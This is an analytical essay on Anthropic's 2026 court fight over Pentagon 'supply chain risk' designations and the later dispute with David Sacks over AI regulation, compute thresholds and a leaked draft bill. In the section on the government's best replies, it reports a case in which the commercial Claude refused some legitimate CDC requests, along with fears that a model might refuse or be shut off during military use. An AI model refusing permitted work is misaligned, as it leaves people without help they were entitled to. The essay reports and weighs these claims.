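Motive is usually the hardest part of a retaliation claim to prove, because officials seldom write down that they are punishing a critic. Hegseth's and Trump's posts made it much easier to prove. Lin quoted "arrogance", "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling" from Hegseth's post, and "Leftwing nut jobs" from Trump's. These phrases are about Anthropic's opinions and manners and have nothing to do with whether its software is secure.

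Both men also accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took this to mean public pressure, because the private talks had been polite and Amodei had offered to help the department switch to another supplier. This is her most debatable inference, because "strong-arm" could have been a complaint about the contract. Hegseth went on to accuse the company of seeking "veto power" over military operations, which sounds like such a complaint.

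Emil Michael's memo of 2 March, the only analysis behind the designation, gave her better evidence than the posts. Michael wrote that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the department, and he listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. The memo was an internal document meant to justify a security decision, so it is harder to dismiss as bluster than a post on X.

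Hegseth and Trump had announced the punishment on social media before anyone had started on the formal findings. In her August order, Lin also wrote that she could see little reason for this unless they wanted to make "a public example" of the company quickly. The government replied that Michael was still trading drafts with Amodei on 4 March, and that it would have stopped negotiating if it had been angry about speech. Lin thought the negotiations supported Anthropic, because a department willing to sign a contract with the company in private could hardly have feared sabotage and must have had some other purpose for the public measures.

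The government can still win a retaliation case when officials have made hostile remarks. Earlier in 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled for Trump against the American Federation of Government Employees, a union that had challenged one of his executive orders as retaliation. The talking points accompanying the order included hostile remarks about unions, but the order itself did not, and it had a plausible basis in national security. Lin distinguished that case because Hegseth and Trump had put their insults in the orders themselves. If they had issued neutrally worded, well-documented orders and kept the insults to separate posts, Anthropic would have had a much harder case.

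The government also asked for a more lenient test. Under *Pickering v. Board of Education*, a 1968 case about a schoolteacher, the government may restrict its employees' speech more than other people's if its interest in working efficiently outweighs their interest in speaking. The Supreme Court extended this test to contractors in 1996. Harlow said it should apply because the department was managing a supplier, although he accepted that warning other companies away from Anthropic would come closer to regulation.

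Lin held that the test did not apply, because the government had used its power over a whole industry, and that Anthropic would have won under the test anyway. Harlow had declined to answer yes or no when she asked him whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

### Notice and a chance to reply

The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process normally requires the government to tell people what it intends to do, and let them object, before it takes away something they have a right to. Under a doctrine called "stigma-plus", damage to a plaintiff's reputation triggers this protection only if the plaintiff also loses some legal right or status.

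Lin compared Anthropic to people named under a Wisconsin law that the Supreme Court considered in 1971. The law let officials post public notices naming someone as an excessive drinker, and nobody could then sell that person alcohol. Hegseth had likewise given Anthropic a shameful label, since the statute defines a supply chain risk as a risk from an "adversary". The label came with a ban that took away Anthropic's right to compete for federal work on the same terms as everyone else.

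The government answered that Anthropic's business had grown during the spring, so its reputation could not have suffered much. But that growth came after Lin had blocked the measures. The government also argued that Anthropic could object afterwards, which the law allows in an emergency. Lin saw no emergency, because the department had used Claude under the same limits for about a year and Hegseth planned to keep using it for up to six more months.

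The outcome might have been different if Anthropic had been able to reply earlier. Michael's memo assumed that Anthropic could switch Claude off in the middle of an operation. Anthropic could have explained why it can't, but it didn't see the memo until after it had sued. In a sworn statement on 17 March, Michael still warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from future updates.

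### The limits of the supply chain statute

Michael argued in his memo that Anthropic's contract terms gave it an "operational veto", which made it a supply chain risk under section 3252. Lin disagreed because Congress had written that law to stop covert tampering, such as malicious code hidden in a component. Anthropic had told the department exactly what it would not allow and why. In her March order, Lin described the idea that an American company could become a potential saboteur by disagreeing with the government as "Orwellian".

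Hegseth had also skipped steps that Congress and his own department required. He had to determine that no milder measure would work and explain to congressional committees which ones he had considered. He asserted in six identical letters that none would work, but nothing in the record suggests that anyone had looked at an alternative. Department rules also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, the under secretary for research, wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

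The timing of Hegseth's post hurt the government's case. Michael finished the reasons for the designation three days after Hegseth had announced it. The government cited a Supreme Court decision that allows an official to begin with a preferred outcome, but in that case the agency had spent six weeks reconsidering. Lin concluded that the department had probably built its justification to fit the announcement. If Hegseth had waited to post, the government would have had a better answer to the charge of pretext, though the designation might still have failed because Lin found that Anthropic's conduct did not meet the definition.

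### What Anthropic lost

Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump's order violated the separation of powers because neither Congress nor the Constitution authorised it. A complaint that a president exceeded a statute is not in itself a constitutional claim, and Anthropic had made only passing references to federal purchasing laws. Lin's August order therefore does not establish that a president lacks the power to order agencies to stop using a supplier, by post or otherwise. She ruled against this ban because of its motive and because Anthropic had no chance to respond.

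Anthropic also lost its claims against the Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve Board, the National Endowment for the Arts and the Executive Office of the President because they had taken no relevant action. Five other agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, won on the claim about unlawful orders because they had taken only interim steps, but they lost on free speech and due process.

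The government may still let contracts run out, end them lawfully or choose a supplier that accepts "any lawful use", as it could on 26 February. Harlow told Lin in July that the Department of War would finish phasing out Anthropic's products by 30 September. Mongan said most of the other agencies were still working with the company. He also accepted that the department could formally try again to designate Anthropic, though he saw no lawful way for it to succeed.

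### Where criticism ends and punishment begins

The Supreme Court confirmed in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may forcefully attack a company's views. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers. The NRA alleged that she had told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Vullo could condemn the NRA and urge companies to shun it, but she could not use her power over those companies to force them to.

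Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by looking at an official's tone, whether the official has power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Lin cited *Vullo* for the general rule in her March order and against the government's claim that no speech was involved in her August order. In *Vullo*, the Supreme Court had rejected the idea that officials can avoid the First Amendment by going after a speaker's business relationships.

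Hegseth did openly what Vullo allegedly did in private. He told companies that depended on his department to immediately cut ties with a speaker he disliked. Law firms warned their clients to take him seriously. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out.

Sacks's October 2025 post accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering was harsh but not coercive. He controlled no agency, told nobody to stop dealing with the company and threatened no penalty. Anthropic may well have worried about losing favour at the White House, but an official's dislike is not in itself a threat. This assessment could change if evidence emerged that Sacks had asked an agency to drop Claude, because the post would then help to show his motive. Neither of Lin's orders mentions Sacks.

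*Lindke v. Freed* addresses an earlier question, whether an official is speaking for the government at all. Under its test, the official must have actual authority to speak for the government on the subject and must claim to be using it. James Freed, the city manager in the case, used one Facebook page for both family photographs and city business. The Supreme Court held that the authority must come from law or settled custom, and that an official-looking page cannot substitute for it.

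Neither order cites *Lindke*, presumably because nobody suggested that Hegseth was writing as a private citizen. *Lindke* involved a local official, but its test is easy to apply to Hegseth. His office puts him in charge of the department's purchasing, and he wrote "I am directing the Department of War". His own lawyers admitted that he had no authority to ban contractors from dealing with Anthropic, but he did have power over military contracts, and an official who misuses a real power still acts for the government.

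Although Sacks posted from a personal account, whether he was speaking for the government is a closer question than that suggests. AI policy was his job, and the White House may have customarily let him speak for it. But he gave an opinion about a company without invoking his office or announcing a decision, so he would probably fail the second half of the test. The answer makes little practical difference, because if he was speaking for himself, the First Amendment protected him, and if he was speaking for the government, *Vullo* allows the government to criticise.

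### The government's best replies

Michael called the March ruling "a disgrace" on X, but his department complied with it for more than five months. The government appealed on 2 April without asking for an emergency stay.

The best argument was about trust. Harlow told Lin that the army can take a rifle apart to see whether it matches the specification, but nobody can do that with a large AI model. The department also needs new models constantly, and the developer could build an undisclosed restriction into each one. A buyer in that position has to judge the supplier's character, and its executives' public statements are reasonable evidence of that character. If a chief executive declares that certain military uses are wrong, the military may fairly wonder whether his next model will refuse to help with them.

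Harlow cited a case from 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He said the department feared a similar refusal when soldiers' lives were at risk. He also took the Anthropic executive's question about a military operation as a sign that the company might build its own moral judgements into a future model. He added that judges should defer to the officials responsible for national security.

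The America First Policy Institute, an allied think tank, made a similar case after the August ruling. In its statement *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed with Lin that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review", but thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

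These are good reasons for a general not to rely on Claude, but they do not explain why the National Endowment for the Arts should be unable to use it to design a website, the example Lin gave in March. The disease agency's problem came from using the wrong version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. Mongan pointed out that a real saboteur would have promised the department anything it wanted and kept quiet. Lin accepted that she owed the government a good deal of deference, but she found no specific reason in the record to suspect sabotage, so she had nothing to defer to.

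### The other designation and the D.C. Circuit

Hegseth made his second designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring two cases over the same dispute. Anthropic has done much worse in the second case.

On 8 April, a panel of three judges refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains vital AI during a war (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*). In its written argument in May, the government denied retaliating and said Hegseth had acted well within his discretion (Setty, 2026, *Pentagon Defends Anthropic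 Security Risk Label At DC Circ*). At the hearing on 19 May, two of the judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, seemed inclined to agree and questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

Katsas and Rao ruled for the government on 25 September, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 law or the Constitution, and that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Trump appointed both judges in the majority and President Biden appointed Lin, but the first President Bush appointed Henderson, so the split is not purely partisan.

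The rulings differ partly because the statutes do. Section 3252 requires an "adversary", while the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may tamper with a system, which makes it easier to apply to an American company with no hostile intent. The 2018 law also lets an agency act before hearing objections in urgent national security cases. But the wording of the statutes cannot explain the disagreement about the Constitution. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking, while the D.C. Circuit upheld a designation that Hegseth signed on the same day in the same dispute.

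The D.C. Circuit has no power over Lin's court, so its ruling did not overturn hers. Together, the two decisions leave Anthropic shut out of the Pentagon's systems and of contractors' work on them. Lin's judgment blocks the much wider bans that Trump and Hegseth posted, which covered use by civilian agencies and contractors' private business.

The D.C. Circuit's decision has worried companies with no stake in Claude. CCIA, a trade association for technology firms, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, even though Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

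On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same panel or the full court ("en banc"). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The petition also cites the ruling's conflict with Lin's decision. The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote that the full court would probably take the case, noting that it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

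The government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which put the appeal on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. The Ninth Circuit would also hear any appeal from the August judgment. If it agrees with Lin and the D.C. Circuit keeps its panel's decision, the two courts will disagree about whether the government unconstitutionally punished Anthropic. The Supreme Court often takes cases to settle such conflicts between appeals courts.

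## August to December 2026: the argument over licensing and regulatory capture

While Anthropic's lawsuits went through the courts, David Sacks repeated the accusation he first made in October 2025, that the company was spreading fear to win rules that would hurt its competitors. By then he had left his post as AI czar and had no authority to give orders. His accusation had become much easier to test, because Anthropic published a detailed plan for federal regulation in June 2026 and a draft bill based on it leaked in October.

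### "A DMV for AI"

The argument restarted in August on All-In, the podcast Sacks co-hosts. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, said "multiple people I trust" had told him about a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had supposedly said that his company "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Baker thought this showed that Amodei wanted only Anthropic and the US government to decide who could use the most powerful AI. Sacks called it "hubristic" and repeated his charge of regulatory capture, Fortune reported.

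Sasha de Marigny, Anthropic's chief brand and communications officer, replied on X that the story was "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks later pointed out that Amodei had not denied the remark himself. The exchange doesn't establish whether Amodei made the remark, since Baker named no witness and de Marigny can't have heard everything Amodei has said in private. It also has little bearing on policy, because a law that exempts small companies does so regardless of what the head of a large one hopes for.

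Amodei responded to Baker's idea, though not to the quotation, in a long post on X over the weekend of 15 August. He wrote that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to think all regulation slows technology down and leads to capture, while most other people see it as a limit on corporate power. He thought both views too simple, because "it's complicated and really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He wrote that Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that would slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies below a certain revenue or training budget. He conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because powerful models need so much computing, but said this was very different from only one or a few companies remaining.

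Sacks replied that any regulatory agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the state departments of motor vehicles, which Americans associate with long waits. He argued that companies would have to wait for their models to be tested and approved, and that China would not make its own companies do the same. He also wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI was "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies thought it was "too powerful to centralize".

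This last point is serious, because the more powerful AI becomes, the more dangerous it is to let one agency decide who may release it. Anthropic had reason to know this. Six months earlier, Pete Hegseth had used a post with no legal basis to try to cut it off from every military contractor. An official with the power to refuse licences could have done similar damage lawfully.

Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, took Amodei's side. He noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though each must follow food safety and labour rules. But opening a restaurant is fairly cheap, so restaurants are a weak comparison for an industry where a single training run can cost many millions of dollars. Amodei's own comparison is closer. In a June essay, he pointed to the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft before they can enter service, according to The Decoder's *Dario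 Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Flying is very safe, and two companies make most large airliners. The cost of designing an airliner probably explains most of that concentration, but the example does not support the claim that strict inspection and lively competition go together.

### Slowing down without permission

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. It proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry manage the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China.

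Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI on X to slow down. He wrote that since the two companies were the frontier, the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them to "agree not to build it". But he told them to stop asking for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel", and to stop demanding an approval process that would replace product liability, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Trump was calling the fear of superintelligent AI a hoax that month, and Sacks told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic". But his argument about liability works even for someone who takes the danger seriously.

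A company that believes its next model is dangerous needs no permit to delay it. If it releases the model anyway, anyone who gets hurt can sue. The developer knows more about the model than any regulator, so it can best decide how much to spend on caution, and the threat of lawsuits gives it a reason to decide well. A careful start-up owes nothing unless its product does harm, and there is no agency for a large company to capture.

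A developer that follows the advice to slow down voluntarily loses ground to its rivals if it acts alone. Competitors could avoid this by slowing down together, but antitrust law is meant to prevent them from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Sacks was therefore recommending an agreement while opposing the legal change that might make it safe to sign. Some joint safety work is probably lawful already, so the companies may not need a waiver as broad as the one he mocked.

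Liability has a different weakness, since a court cannot take more from a company than it has. Suppose a company worth $2 billion is about to release a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most $2 billion, so its own expected loss is only $2 million. The threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to spend more than that on prevention. Liability works much better for ordinary accidents, where the company can pay for the damage. Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, although few insurers could cover a trillion-dollar loss either.

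Constantin compared Sacks's proposal with European law. From 9 December 2026 the European Union treats software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person must prove that the software was defective but not that its maker was careless. This supports Sacks's view that product liability can apply to AI, but it is a poor precedent for relying on liability alone, because the EU also regulates the largest models directly under its AI Act of 2024.

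In his November essay, Amodei asked for regulation "in addition to" existing product liability and wrote that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Anthropic had taken much the same position in its June plan. Sacks told the companies to stop demanding an approval process that supersedes liability, but Anthropic had not proposed one.

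Sacks also questioned whether METR, a nonprofit that evaluates Anthropic's models, was independent enough. A month later, several safety advocates made a similar complaint about Anthropic's draft bill.

### The leaked draft

In June, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed that the largest developers test their models for a short list of catastrophic risks, publish the results and let an outside evaluator check them. It also offered several ways for the government to stop a dangerous model. The company promised "substantial financial backing" for its policy proposals, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026). Some congressional offices wanted to see the plan as legal text, so Anthropic's staff drafted a bill, which Politico published on Friday 16 October.

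TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes how the government could block a model under the draft. An evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine the developer and its models. The developer could pay the evaluator as long as the payment did not affect the evaluator's independence. An evaluator that found a serious danger would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model could cause at least $1 billion of damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. No other federal agency could halt the model.

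Sacks posted about the draft the next day under the heading "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quoted him as saying that some of the draft's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In August he had rejected any regulatory agency for AI, but now he was willing to consider some rules and mainly argued about which companies they should cover.

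Safety advocates thought the draft was too weak. Hashim (2026) found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill of July, in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The judge would give no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluator, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users. The draft did not mention the harm of leaving the model on the market. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the bill made him "viscerally angry". Hashim did think its provisions on security and automated AI research were better than the FRONTIER Act's.

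*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described Anthropic, a company known for promoting safety, as suddenly on the defensive. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, defended the draft in a post reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wrote that the damage threshold came from California law and that the power to halt a model was substantial enough to need safeguards against abuse. But he accepted that the bar could not be "so high that the power never gets used". He also promised narrower language on preemption, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the planned revision on 20 October.

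On Monday 7 December Amodei said he had not read the text himself. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said the team had gone beyond its task by turning some legislative concepts into a complete document, and that the document's wording on preemption was too broad. He said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed and that he would personally join the lobbying in the coming months.

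If Amodei had not read the draft, it is poor evidence that he personally schemed to capture the regulators, but it is still good evidence of what Anthropic asked Congress for. The company's staff had given the text to lawmakers, and in October a spokesperson had called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". It would also be a little worrying if a chief executive who considers AI legislation this urgent had not read his own company's draft.

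### The November proposals

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), which listed five principles for a federal law. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems take over designing better AI systems. One limit would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also give the government a way to control the pace of frontier development.

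He also distanced himself from the draft's preemption of state law. He wrote that any federal law should be mostly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

Sacks responded the same day, and Axios quoted him calling the plan "regulatory capture". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) gives his reasoning. The 10^25 threshold was about 100 times lower than the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models, so rules meant for the most advanced systems would also cover developers of much weaker ones. Well-funded companies could absorb the cost more easily than small firms and independent developers.

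Some safety researchers had the opposite complaint. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China. He wanted a pause in AI research as soon as possible.

### How far a line at 10^25 reaches

The compute threshold is only one step in Sacks's argument. For the argument to hold, safety rules must cost money to follow, and much of that cost must be fixed, so that it weighs more on small companies. The rules must also cover those companies, now or later, and the large companies that support the rules must gain more from weaker competition than they lose by complying.

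The first two steps are sound. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer would have to publish a safety framework and a risk report every six months, hire an evaluator, test its defences against intruders, report serious incidents within 15 days and certify its compliance every year. Most of this work depends on the models a company builds rather than how many customers it has.

Whether small companies must comply depends on the rules' thresholds. SB 53 sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations and reserves the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic's framework sets a compute threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, which the EU's AI Act also uses to presume that a model poses systemic risk. But the framework covers only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

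A rough calculation shows that a compute line gets cheaper to reach over time. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, which is plausible for an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A training run of 10^25 operations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, and a run of 10^26 would cost about $140 million. If the price of computing halves every two years, the smaller run will cost $3.5 million after four years. After a little less than seven years, a company will be able to reach SB 53's line for the $14 million it now costs to reach Anthropic's. Salaries and failed experiments would add a great deal to these figures, but the cost of reaching each line would still fall.

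Sacks is therefore right that a fixed compute threshold covers more companies every year. The table applies the rules to four invented companies, assuming that all their revenue comes from AI. The last has annual revenue of $65 billion, the figure Bloomberg attributed to Anthropic in August, according to Fortune.

| Invented company | Largest training run | Annual revenue | AI research spending | A 10^25 line alone | Anthropic's framework | SB 53 |
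|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 3 × 10^25 | $80 million | $150 million | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Mid-sized challenger | 3 × 10^25 | $600 million | $400 million | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| Newcomer with rich investors | 2 × 10^26 | $100 million | $700 million | Covered | Exempt | Lighter duties |
| Frontier company | 5 × 10^26 | $65 billion | Over $1 billion | Covered | Covered | All duties |

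The start-up can train a model above 10^25 for about $42 million, and in a few years for much less, but the financial test in Anthropic's framework would not cover it until it passed one of the two dollar thresholds. The framework also adjusts the $500 million threshold for inflation. According to TechSpot, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the draft bill represented the framework's proposals. If the draft kept both parts of the test, cheaper computing alone could not bring most of Silicon Valley under the bill, and an independent developer would have no duties.

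*Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026), an analysis from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, counts only five companies that currently meet the framework's test: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The count is probably a bit low, since Amazon and Microsoft also train large models, but most Silicon Valley companies still don't meet the test.

Sacks wrote "eventually", so he could still be right. More software companies will earn $500 million a year from AI as the market grows, and cheap computing will let more of them train their own models. The framework also does not say how to count the computing behind a model adapted from another company's. If the original developer's training counts, a large software company could cross the threshold by customising an open model. Congress could fix this with a sentence specifying whether that training counts.

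The regulatory capture argument is strongest for mid-sized challengers. If the duties cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, they would take 4 per cent of revenue from a company that had just reached $500 million, compared with 0.03 per cent from one with $65 billion. Relative to revenue, the burden would be about 130 times heavier on the smaller company, which is also the kind most likely to become a serious competitor to Anthropic. SB 53 exempts the smaller company as long as it trains its models with less than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's framework would scale penalties with revenue, but not the duties themselves. Phasing in the duties as a company grows would answer much of Sacks's objection.

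Raising the compute line, as his comparison with 10^27 suggests, would create a different problem, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. A model below a high line today may be as capable as one that was far above it a few years ago, and some leading models may already need far fewer than 10^27 operations. Cheaper computing has the opposite effect, making a fixed line cover more companies than lawmakers intended. Anthropic's framework acknowledges that better training methods let more dangerous models fall below a fixed line, and suggests that a threshold based on what models can do may eventually make more sense. That would be harder to apply, because a company might not know whether the law covered its model until it had built and tested it.

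### Approval queues

Sacks's image of models waiting in line at a government office fits a licensing system, in which a developer may not release a model until an agency approves it. Amodei's comparison with aircraft inspection suggested a similar system. Under the leaked draft, however, a company could release a model without approval, and the Commerce Department would have to go to court to stop it. The framework included an option for an agency to prohibit further releases by a developer that had skipped its tests or hired an unqualified evaluator, but a company could avoid this by following the rules.

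The November proposals are closer to a waiting period. A wait of 60 to 90 days is a real drawback, and rivals abroad would not have to observe it. But it would apply when a developer wanted to use a much stronger model to build its successor, so the burden would fall on the leading companies. A company still catching up would lose no time and might gain some on the leaders.

Where approval queues exist, they are hardest on a company with one product. A start-up that spends $10 million a month and has nothing else to sell loses $30 million during a 90-day wait, while a large developer can keep selling its existing models. This is a good reason to exempt small firms from any approval process and to give the agency a deadline.

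The administration had already created something like a queue without any rules for it. In June it temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided who could use Mythos. Mowshowitz argued that this "ad hoc" blocking had damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology, and that it would be much better to have a formal power to block a model quickly, followed by a quick court challenge. In 2026 the alternative to regulation for the most capable models was often a decision by one cabinet secretary, rather than the free market with which Sacks's posts compare regulation.

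### Open models

Rules can also weaken competition by making it hard to release open models, as Yann LeCun had warned in November 2025. Amodei wrote in July that Anthropic had never supported a ban on such models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". But he wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Forkast, which reported his position, thought mandatory tests would favour established companies.

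A rule that applies equally to open and closed models can still be harder on open ones. Under one option in Anthropic's framework, the government could act when a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". The developer of a closed model can cite the filters on its servers and the accounts it has suspended. Users of an open model can remove its safeguards, so an honest evaluator would have to give those safeguards much less credit. The government could also order a developer to restrict access to a model already in use, which the publisher of an open model cannot do once people have downloaded it.

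If the model could really help someone build a biological weapon, this difference is a reason for the rule, because the missing safeguards are part of the danger. A law that ignored them would favour open models for no good reason. But if the evaluators are too cautious, the rule would remove some of Anthropic's cheapest competition without making anyone safer. Whether the rule is justified therefore depends heavily on how well evaluators can measure danger, and Anthropic's framework describes the evaluation of frontier AI as a young discipline.

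Most open models come from companies that the revenue test exempts or that train below 10^25, so the problem mainly concerns the strongest ones. Some of those come from Chinese publishers, over which an American agency has little power. American publishers might then bear costs that their Chinese competitors avoid, which is the hardest part of Sacks's argument about China to answer.

Some of the largest companies in the industry also oppose limits on open models. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter of 24 July, organised by Microsoft, in which 235 corporate signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon, argued that closed models are not inherently safe because they too can be breached or misused. OpenAI signed later. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Amazon rents out computers to run models on, so both have commercial reasons to defend open models,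 just as Anthropic has commercial reasons to worry about them.

### Who gains if the rules bind only the largest companies

If a law covers only five or ten very large developers, the companies too small to be covered benefit first, because they avoid the costs and the leaders may have to slow down. Sacks predicts the opposite, so the exemptions matter more to his argument than anything Amodei may have said in private.

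Anthropic would probably gain on the other large companies. It already publishes risk reports and has embedded evaluators, so it would have to change little under a law that required both, while a competitor without them would have to start from scratch. Huxiu argues that the rules would also let Anthropic use its reputation for safety to compete for government contracts. This is a plausible commercial motive, but any company that adopts a good practice early would benefit when the law requires it of everyone.

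The best evidence for capture in the leaked draft is that it would have protected every frontier developer from the government, which has little to do with start-ups. It would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law. The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules later.

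Anthropic understandably wanted some of the draft's protections, because Trump and Hegseth had tried to ban it through social media posts in February. Requiring a court hearing before the government can halt a model is a sensible protection against that kind of treatment. Hashim, who disliked the draft, saw it as the work of a company defending itself against a "capricious executive branch". But the draft would have protected OpenAI, Google and other developers equally, and left the public with fewer ways to stop any of them.

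Sacks focused on the compute threshold, although the financial test already resolves most of his objection to it. The override of state laws was a better example of a large company writing rules to suit itself, but he had spent more than a year asking Congress for such an override.

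## Officials' posts about effective altruists, "doomers" and safety groups

Most safety advocates are nonprofits and campaigners with no models to sell, so the charge of regulatory capture fits them less well than it fits a company that could profit from the rules it asks for. Officials instead portrayed these advocates as the product of a small circle of rich effective altruists who pay for alarm about AI. Sacks began making this argument on X in June 2025, four months before he accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. By September 2026 the Department of War was mocking the movement from an official account, and Trump was calling the fear of AI a hoax.

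### From "influence operation" to "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In his June 2025 posts, Sacks linked warnings about AI and jobs to effective altruists and an "influence operation". The best-known such warning came from Amodei, who told Axios in May that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. "Influence operation" usually means a covert campaign to change public opinion, often by a foreign government, so the phrase implied that the people behind the warnings were hiding something as well as exaggerating.

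An official who dislikes a warning can dispute the evidence, for instance by showing that employment has not fallen, question the motives of the people giving the warning, or ridicule them. Only an argument about the evidence can show that the warning is false. Knowing who paid an advocate mostly helps the public decide how carefully to check the advocate's claims, since a paid advocate may still be right. Ridicule takes only a second to read and shows supporters which side to take.

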